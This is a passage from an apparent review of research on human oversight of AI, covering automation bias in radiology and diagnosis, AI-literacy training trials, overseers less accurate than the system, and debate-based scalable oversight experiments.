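| Gaube and colleagues: other physicians | 38% | 25% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
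| Gaube and colleagues: radiologists | 50% | 10% | 5.3 | 3.0 |

In every study, the group with the most expertise did better than the advice alone. The less expert groups did worse than the advice alone, except for the early residents, who received wrong advice half the time. Several of the margins are small enough to be due to chance. Experts also look better in the table because the advice was wrong so often. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, the ratio needed is 9, which only the advanced residents reached, and at 2% it is 49. However, readers would probably override a more accurate system less often, so their *h* and *f* would change too.

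### Studies outside radiology

A study of tutoring suggests that experts do not always make better overseers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people recruited online who had never tutored, both using an AI system that was right 80% of the time. The novices followed more of the wrong advice but were more accurate overall, because they also followed more of the correct advice. The tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions in favour of their own judgment. In most conditions, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone.

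An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would therefore prefer the novices. But someone who always agrees with the system cannot be more accurate than the system, so paying them to oversee it achieves nothing. The tutors could in principle have beaten 80%, but they overrode too many correct answers, like the earlier hypothetical expert who didn't know how rarely the system failed.

Radiologists, like the tutors, can ignore correct AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier work in which experienced radiologists were more likely to do so, especially when the advice contradicted their first diagnosis.

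First impressions may explain some of this reluctance. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes an experiment in which people with and without knowledge of insects reviewed the output of a simulated classifier that made many mistakes. Only those who knew about insects formed a first impression of the system, presumably because the others couldn't tell which answers were wrong. When the knowledgeable participants saw errors early, they trusted the system less over time and were reluctant to use it again. A radiologist who catches two serious errors in the first week might ignore a good system for months.

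*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) also shows that resisting wrong advice is not enough. Misleading AI lowered non-experts' accuracy by 17 percentage points in an art task and professionals' accuracy by 7 points in a dermatology task. The tasks were different, so the gap may not be due to expertise. In the art task, the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. One would expect this if some people were more stubborn than others but no better at telling good advice from bad.

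### Why the results differ

The type of error probably explains part of the difference between the neuroradiologists, who were not swayed by false alarms, and the experienced mammogram readers, who were wrong more than half the time. A false alarm marks a specific spot, which a neuroradiologist can examine and recognise as a normal loop in a blood vessel. When a system misses something, there is no mark to check, so the reader has to search the whole image despite being told that it is fine.

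*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports an eye-tracking study of such misses. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at those scans. The aneurysm study tested only false alarms, so its neuroradiologists might have done much worse if the software had missed real aneurysms. The benign label on the hospital's suspicious scan is also a miss, the type of error that is harder to catch.

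The difficulty of the case also matters. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice was particularly harmful in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss things. Expertise helps most when the expert can see the problem, which was easy in the written breast cases because the text stated the findings.

The timing of the advice may have made a difference too. In the radiography study, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and wrong advice then lowered their scores by less than 10 points. Some may have stuck with their first answer, as Sterz and colleagues would hope. But the AI was wrong so often that people may have stopped trusting it, and trust did fall during the study. The neuroradiologists, however, had to look at the software's marks first, and this did not harm their performance.

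The result for neuroradiologists comes from only three people, and the result for very experienced mammogram readers from only five. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, those five readers' accuracy had a rough 95% confidence interval of 34% to 57%, based on the variation among them, compared with 10% to 29% for the inexperienced readers. The experts' advantage in the mammogram experiment is therefore probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

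### Years of experience and specialist skill

The number of years a radiologist has worked may not predict well whether they will catch errors, although a hospital choosing an overseer can easily look it up.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger mammography experiment, again with a simulated system, in which 92 radiologists scored each breast separately. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. How often and how recently they had read mammograms made no significant difference to their errors. Overall, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the suggestions.

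This seems to contradict the smaller experiment, in which experienced readers did clearly better. But more than half of these 92 radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so the sample contained few real specialists. The smaller experiment also found little difference between readers with a month or two of practice and those with about 13 months. Experience may help only after years of seeing many breast images, and that effect would be hard to detect in a sample of mostly occasional readers.

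Training in the specific task looks more promising than general seniority. In the aneurysm study, one neuroradiologist had nine years in radiology, only a few more than the general radiologists' five to six and a half. The advanced residents in the breast-imaging study were still trainees. Neither study can fully separate the effect of specialist training from that of experience, though, because the more specialised readers had also worked longer. In other professions too, people with more years in the job are not always more skilled, as with examiners who compare faces with passport photos.

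The largest study of this question, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), analysed how 140 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patient cases with and without AI predictions. The AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others', but neither years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging, experience with AI tools nor skill without AI predicted who benefited.

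Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another. Using the same cases for both would have suggested that weaker radiologists benefited most. Radiologists who do badly by chance without AI will usually do better next time, and that improvement would be wrongly attributed to the AI.

Some reviews do find that less experienced readers gain more from AI assistance. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found this in several studies, but many of the groups contained only one reader. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* also concludes that less experienced readers generally gained most, which is plausible because beginners miss many fractures that good software would find.

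Experience could still help radiologists catch serious AI errors, even if it doesn't predict how much they benefit from AI on average. In the data that Yu and colleagues analysed, about 176,000 assessments involved AI predictions within 20 points of the correct probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, and only 371 involved predictions that were off by more than 80. These very wrong predictions made the radiologists' own estimates about 17 points worse on average, but they were so rare that a radiologist who caught all of them would hardly stand out in the overall results.

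The study also found that radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it. An accurate radiologist who gains nothing from the software is a better choice of overseer than a weaker one who improves a lot but still makes more mistakes. This is a reason to choose overseers by the tests on difficult scans described earlier rather than by years of service.

Familiarity with AI didn't help either. Experience with AI or older detection software made no significant difference to errors among the 92 mammogram readers, and self-reported knowledge of AI didn't predict who would be misled in the experiment with 265 physicians. These results are evidence against the idea that generic training could replace domain expertise. But using AI or feeling knowledgeable about it differs from taking a good course, so trials of physicians with AI training test the idea more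 directly.

### From laboratory cases to daily work

None of the medical experiments included anyone like the hospital's administrator, who knows about AI but can't read a scan. Even the "inexperienced" readers were medical professionals or students in the field. Radiologists with a month or two of mammography experience corrected only 20% of wrong suggestions, so an administrator would probably do no better, though none of these studies tested that.

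AI errors are also far more common in experiments than in routine use, so participants may be unusually alert, as overseers may be when a hospital plants errors. But readers who use the same system every day may learn where it tends to fail, which they can't learn in a session with a handful of cases. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether radiologists got better at using AI with practice.

Disease is often more common in experiments than in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, whereas well over 99% of women in a screening programme do not have cancer. A reader who expects cancer in half the scans may be less willing to believe a benign label.

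Participants usually lack things they would have at work, such as earlier images or a colleague to ask, and their mistakes don't harm patients. Responsibility for real patients could make doctors more careful, but it could also make them defer to the AI. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel legally obliged to follow up the software's findings even when they doubted there was an aneurysm.

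In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats results from simulated reading experiments as hypotheses to test further. The review discusses them alongside MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their workload fell by 44%. Wrong advice can thus mislead individual readers even when a screening programme finds more cancers overall. But the trial's totals don't show whether the radiologists caught the cancers that the AI missed, or whether the AI found enough extra cancers to make up for those that both missed.

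## Experiments on training people to oversee AI

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Twenty hours of AI training did not stop a group of doctors in Pakistan from following bad advice from ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, a team led from Lahore University of Management Sciences gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all of them had taken a course on what large language models (the AI behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts for them and how to judge their answers critically. The course was several times longer than the afternoon session an employer might give its whole staff.

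The doctors could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each of the six cases. Half of them got the recommendations unchanged, and for the other half the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry for the trial, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The doctors therefore should have had both the AI literacy and the domain expertise to catch them.

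Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Under the scoring rules in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), another registration of the trial, doctors earned points for correct diagnoses, for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and for choosing sensible next steps. On the leading diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

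These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with flawed advice scored only about 62% on the cases where the advice was wrong. That assumption may not hold, because a doctor who spotted one error might have stopped trusting sound advice too, which would spread the loss over all six cases. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the advice may have been larger.

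The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all the doctors had it. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 points, which would mean the course halved the loss, or they might have lost the same 14. They might even have lost less, if the course made doctors more eager to use ChatGPT. In any case, a large problem remained after 20 hours of training.

As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, nobody worked without AI, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. For example, if the doctors would have scored 70% on the three flawed cases unaided, about 15 of the 23 points between the groups on those cases would come from the loss of correct advice.

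In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection, that bad information misleads people whatever its source. A mistaken textbook or a confident colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports this, since doctors did no better or worse when the researchers attributed the same advice to a human expert. But the objection concerns why the scores fell, and an overseer who accepts a wrong output has failed whatever the reason. The reason matters more for deciding what to teach. If people defer too readily to advice from any source, a hospital may gain more by having its radiologists write down their own reading before seeing the AI's output than by teaching them how language models work.

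### Trained doctors with and without AI

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial by the same team, which randomly assigned 60 doctors, all trained in AI, to work with or without a language model. Of these, 58 finished. Those with the model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

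This makes it a little more plausible that much of the gap in the first trial arose because doctors lost the help that unaltered advice would have given them. If those doctors would also have scored in the 40s on their own, even flawed advice helped them, perhaps because a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis can still contain useful findings or next steps. The comparison is shaky, though. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 85% in one trial and 71% in the other, so the cases or the doctors probably differed.

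Both groups in the trial had the same education and differed only in whether they could use the model, so the results don't support the abstract's conclusion that AI education is critically needed.

Comparing this result with an earlier American trial does not isolate the effect of training. That trial, reported by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, did not select doctors for AI training. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Pakistani trial, doctors scored 71% with AI and 43% without it, so the two trials differ mainly in how doctors did without AI. The Pakistani doctors had far more room to improve, which could explain the larger benefit even if training contributed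 nothing.

The language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who could consult it. Some of the doctors presumably didn't consult it, or rejected good advice, as the experienced tutors did when they overrode too many correct suggestions. A course that taught only scepticism would lead people to reject good advice more often.

### Telling doctors which advice to doubt

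Doctors trained in AI did better when they also had a hint about which recommendations to distrust. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers based these ratings on the average from three language models from different families. Doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

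The trial tested the two additions together, so its results don't show which one helped. The traffic light probably did more, since the benchmark figure was the same for all six cases and gave no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. A general course on AI also gives no reason to doubt one particular recommendation more than another.

Traffic lights may work less well on real errors. The researchers inserted the wrong diagnoses themselves, and a different language model might easily detect that a planted diagnosis doesn't fit the case. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material may make the same one and show a green light. The overseer would then see a green light beside ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis and get no warning.

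This kind of display would be a provider's design measure under Article 14 of the AI Act, and the deployer couldn't count it as part of an overseer's competence.

### A lecture for medical students

A lecture on the limits of AI did not enable medical students to tell when AI was misleading them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 185 second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other 94 students did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently couldn't tell whether the change was for the better.

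Like the Lahore trials, the pilot had no untrained group. It also used only one case, and its students did not yet know much medicine. The students who had done worst before using the chatbot gained most, but this may partly reflect the chance effect that Yu and colleagues avoided by measuring skill on separate cases. The researchers who ran the pilot still see promise in combining lessons on AI with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion. That is reasonable, but the pilot did not measure how much the lecture contributed.

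### Warnings about AI errors

Measuring the effect of training requires a comparison with untrained people. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports such a comparison for very brief training, consisting of a sentence or two on a screen.

Participants pretended to be doctors diagnosing an invented disease. They judged whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells, which determined whether the patient was ill. Before starting, they had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly. A simulated AI then recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 but wrong on all 10 samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

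In the first experiment, 175 university students received one of three descriptions of the AI. The table shows how often they made mistakes on the 10 samples with wrong advice, and what they later guessed the AI's error rate had been. The true rate was 16.7%.

| What participants read about the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong | Their estimate of its error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 27% |
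| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 35% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 22% |

The first two descriptions mean the same thing, but only the one that mentioned errors produced a clear improvement over no information. The difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. By then, the students who had read nothing about accuracy were following the AI more and more, while the warned students stayed cautious.

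The warning did not make people reject much good advice. Across all 60 samples, the warned students made about 2.1 errors each, the uninformed students about 3.4, and the AI 10. In the earlier formula, the warning raised *h*, the share of the AI's errors that students corrected, from 71% to 87%, while *f*, the share of its correct outputs that they spoiled, rose only from about 1% to 1.6%. The extra suspicion did little harm because a suspicious student could look at the picture again and see the answer.

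A vaguer warning also reduced mistakes in the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online. Half of them read that AI systems are not infallible and can make biased or wrong recommendations. They made mistakes on about 17% of the samples with wrong advice, compared with about 30% for those who had not read the warning. The difference persisted when the researchers switched off the AI and participants classified more samples alone. Those who had not read the warning kept making the AI's mistake about 28% of the time, twice as often as those who had.

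The third experiment added a group who worked without AI from the start. Warned participants who worked with AI still made more errors than this group, so the warning removed only some of the harm. Nearly everyone could do the task well without AI.

*Check the box!*, an article about AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulation study with similar results. Participants did better than a control group when they had learned about automation bias and the researchers had urged them to verify the system. Working in a crew instead of alone made no difference. Yet the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects both novices and experts. These findings are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, since warnings made errors less common in these experiments but many remained.

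It is unclear how long the improvement lasts. The second experiment took participants about 14 minutes, and an overseer may forget a warning after two months and several thousand correct labels.

### Practice with real failures

People learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told that it might. The best evidence comes from a Berlin group that had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve blocked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and recent trends.

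In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested how 88 students used an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The students first practised finding faults by hand for about four hours, and had to pass a test on another day to take part. The researchers then told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnosis before accepting it. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then diagnosed 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving every student a wrong diagnosis at the end.

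| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Experiencing one failure cut the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. All the students had heard the same warning, so this is the effect of adding experience to a warning.

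The effect on checking lasted throughout the longer sessions, which had four blocks of 30 minutes. Students who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the data they needed to verify each diagnosis, while the others looked at 92%. But the table shows that the difference in errors, which was large after 5 correct diagnoses, was only one student after 20. With 22 people in each group, this drop could easily be due to chance. It could also mean that two hours of good performance were enough to remove most of the benefit, which would be a problem for a radiologist who goes months between obvious mistakes by the software.

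Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened all the data that contradicted it, and 4 of those 5 seem to have looked at the data without properly taking it in. A hospital that monitors only whether its radiologists open each image would mistake people like these for careful overseers.

Experience also teaches people mainly about the particular failure they experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 students, one of whom they later excluded, to use the same kind of aid. All of the students heard that it could fail. During training, half also saw it miss 2 of 10 faults without raising an alarm.

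In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. 80% of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The next time the aid missed a fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned nearly as much from one miss during the test as the second group had from training.

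At the end, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. They had learned to watch for missing alarms but not to doubt a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the Berlin group that found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

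The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis also varies widely, even when the task is nearly the same. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a range of 21% to 75% across the research group's earlier experiments. Some of that spread is noise, because the samples were only about two dozen students.

At the hospital, a missed alarm is like the software labelling a scan that shows cancer "benign", and a wrong diagnosis is more like it marking a harmless cyst. Training radiologists on the software's false alarms might therefore do little to make them search harder when it reports nothing. The EDPS recommends showing operators a sample of the system's past failures, and these experiments suggest that the sample should include each kind of failure separately. They also suggest that planting occasional errors in daily work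 would be better than a single training day, because radiologists would keep seeing failures.

The results from the spacecraft simulation may not fully carry over to the clinic. In the simulation, students could usually tell from the data whether a diagnosis was right, so a student who became more suspicious and checked would mostly reach the correct answer. A radiologist who becomes more suspicious and looks again at a faint shadow may still not know what it is, and may call more healthy women back for further tests.

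### AI knowledge and overconfidence

A little knowledge of AI may be worse than none. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security scenario, sometimes with advice from AI. People with the least background in AI tended slightly to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most.

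Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge at random, so it may not have caused this pattern. People who already like AI may both learn a bit about it and trust it more. If knowledge did cause the pattern, an introductory course could turn a wary beginner into an overconfident user. But in the radiology experiments, neither experience with AI tools nor self-reported knowledge of AI predicted who would resist wrong advice, which makes a strong effect in either direction less likely.

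Accurate knowledge of a system doesn't guarantee that people will use it well either. In the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimate of its error rate, at 22%, but still followed its wrong advice most often. A deployer might well use a written test on the error rate as evidence of competence, but such a test would have ranked these students first.

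People are also poor judges of whether AI has helped them. The students in that experiment who made more errors by following the AI rated it as more helpful. To find out whether its radiologists catch the software's mistakes, a hospital needs to test them on cases with known answers, not only ask them whether the software helps.

### Which abilities training improves

In the experiments where training clearly worked, nearly all participants could already judge the AI's output. The students in the cell-counting task could see which colour was more common, and the spacecraft students had passed a test in finding faults by hand. Training made them use those skills more often.

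| Training | Ability it improved | What participants could already do |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that AI makes errors | Rejecting wrong recommendations | See the right answer in the picture |
| Practice with wrong diagnoses | Checking diagnoses and rejecting a wrong one | Find faults by hand |
| Practice with missed alarms | Noticing a fault when no alarm sounds | Find faults by hand |
| A 20-hour AI course | Not measured, as there was no untrained group | Practise medicine |
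| A lecture on AI and its limits | Not measured, as there was no untrained group | Some basic medicine |

A simple model can explain why this matters for choosing an overseer. Suppose that an overseer corrects an error only if they check the output properly and then recognise what is wrong. The share of errors they correct is then:

*h* = *c* × *r*

Here *c* is the share of wrong outputs that they check properly, and *r* is the share of those checked outputs in which they recognise the error. Warnings and practice with failures mainly raise *c*. Domain expertise mostly determines *r*, and *h* cannot exceed *r*.

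In an invented example, a radiologist checks 60% of the wrong labels properly and recognises the cancer in 70% of those, so *h* is 42%. If training raises *c* to 90%, *h* rises to 63%, a gain of 21 percentage points. For an administrator who starts with the same habits but recognises only 5% of the cancers, the same course raises *h* from 3% to 4.5%, a gain of 1.5 points. The model leaves out people who recognise an error and defer anyway, but any realistic figures for reading mammograms would give a similar contrast. With the exam software, where almost anyone can recognise a sneeze, the same course could be nearly all that an overseer needs.

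The experiments give good support for training overseers to stay aware of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)) and some support for training them to monitor a system (part of point (a)). They support training in when to override an output (point (d)) only for people who can already tell when an output is wrong. Courses that teach the judgment itself, such as those in comparing faces, could raise *r*, but they are domain training, not generic training about AI.

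A modest trial could test this directly. Researchers could give a good AI course to half of a group of radiologists and half of a group of administrators, then show everyone scans that the software had labelled wrongly, mixed with many it had labelled correctly. If radiologists catch 50% of the errors without the course and 60% with it, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 390 judgments of wrongly labelled scans from each half of the radiologists. If each person sees ten such scans, that means 39 radiologists with the course and 39 without, or somewhat more if some radiologists are consistently better than others.

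## Experiments with overseers who know less than the system

An expert is useful as an overseer mainly because they can spot the system's errors. This is harder when the system is more accurate than the expert. If a doctor is right less often than the software, the doctor will be wrong in most cases where the two disagree.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system the company announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO works step by step, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It chooses what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revises its diagnosis as the results come in. Language models play the parts of a panel of doctors who discuss the case. Most medical AI instead takes in a patient's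 symptoms, test results and scans all at once.

Microsoft's AI diagnostic system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

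The physicians were generalists working alone. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that cases this hard normally go to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not test. A kidney specialist might do far better than 36% on the kidney cases. So the study is good evidence that a generalist would struggle to oversee this system, but much weaker evidence about specialists.

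The result is probably not specific to one product, though. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases by itself, with only a short prompt. In an earlier version of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the system scored 80% and generalists 20%. Another *Science* study, summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), found that OpenAI's older o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases.

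### What a less accurate overseer can add

An overseer who is usually wrong can still help if they are right in some of the cases the system gets wrong. The table assumes that the system's mistakes and the overseer's are unrelated, and it covers 100 hard cases, of which the system gets 83 right. The 70% figure for a specialist is invented.

| Overseer's accuracy alone | System right, overseer wrong | System wrong, overseer right | Best possible joint result |
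|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (generalist without references) | 65 cases | 4 cases | 87% |
| 36% (generalist with references) | 53 cases | 6 cases | 89% |
| 70% (hypothetical specialist) | 25 cases | 12 cases | 95% |

The generalist with references has a better answer than the system in 6 cases and a worse one in 53. To reach 89%, this doctor would have to override the system in exactly those 6 cases, which nobody could do. The specialist is also less accurate than the system but has twice as many chances to correct it and far fewer to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Domain expertise therefore remains valuable after a system becomes more accurate than the experts, although they need to be much more reluctant to override it.

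The assumption of unrelated mistakes probably flatters all three overseers, because cases that are hard for the system tend to be hard for people.

However, an overseer can see that something is wrong without knowing the right diagnosis. In Microsoft's simulation, the case file supplied the answers to the system's questions. In a hospital, a patient might misunderstand a question, or a nurse might enter one patient's blood results under another's name. A doctor who has examined the patient can notice that the record doesn't match, even if the doctor could not have made the diagnosis. This still requires medical knowledge, because the doctor has to know which details are implausible.

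### Doctors working with an AI that outscores them

Doctors who work with an AI that is better than they are tend to improve without overtaking it. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The AI gave its own analysis, then listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticised each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own.

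| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The clinicians did no better than the AI alone. They did not do significantly worse either, but the AI's score came from only 30 responses, so the trial could easily have missed a small difference. (The 90% in the paper's abstract appears to be the AI's median score.) A doctor's years of practice made no significant difference.

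These scores are still higher than those in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases. In that trial, an ordinary chatbot barely improved doctors' scores, while the AI alone had a median score of 92%. The collaborative design may explain the difference, but the later group of doctors also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI before, compared with 32% of the earlier group.

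Among the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, seeing it raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. Nearly all the doctors said afterwards that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence, so their confidence would not have helped them identify the cases in which their score fell.

The EDPS and the Dutch authority both suggest having reviewers decide some cases without the system's output, but this trial's result on the order of work complicates that advice. Doctors who started with the AI's analysis scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is to be expected if the AI is usually right, because being swayed by it then usually helps. But an overseer is there for the cases in which the AI is wrong, and the trial included no planted errors to measure how many each group caught.

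The doctor's answers influenced the AI too, although Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering them. The AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 cases where it could see them, compared with 3% of 29 matching cases where it had not seen any. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the doctor's answer out of the AI's input until both have answered.

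In one exchange, the AI stated that a patient had a fever, and the participating doctor objected that the case description did not say so. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The AI then corrected its statement. The AI probably had far more information about rare diseases than the doctor, but the doctor caught this error by reading the case carefully and knowing what counts as a fever.

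RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes an editorial in which Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar call for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists. This could prevent them from distorting each other's judgment. But if the AI handled some scans alone, the hospital would still need someone able to notice when it got them wrong.

### Checking expert answers with web access

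The best-known test of whether non-experts can make up for missing knowledge by looking things up is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes found later, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they spent over 30 minutes on average and could use the web freely.

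Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, the non-experts' score of 34% means that they knew the answer to about 12% of the questions, compared with about 53% for the experts. Half an hour is far longer than an overseer would normally have for one output.

GPT-4 scored only 39% when GPQA came out, and newer models have since overtaken the experts. The human scores are still informative, because people's ability to work out graduate-level chemistry from web pages has presumably not changed much. However, GPQA measures how well people answer questions, not how well they check an AI's answers, and checking can be easier. For example, someone who can't factor a large number can quickly check two suggested factors by multiplying them, but many medical answers have no such quick check.

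In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told participants that an AI was right most of the time but not always, and let them research its answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. An administrator who searches the web for reasons to accept a "benign" label could likewise become more confident in a label that is wrong.

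### Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

In a debate experiment, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported the most encouraging results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about a long story that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

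Hearing both sides helps judges reach the right answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had used human debaters in a similar experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

But the judges in both experiments could have understood the story if they'd had access to it. Anyone able to read the text could have answered most of the questions, and genuine quotations gave the judges part of it. By contrast, the hospital's administrator can see the whole mammogram but can't interpret it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this distinction with AI judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). The judges did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judges lacked.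 When everyone had the same information and the debaters were simply more capable, the results were mixed.

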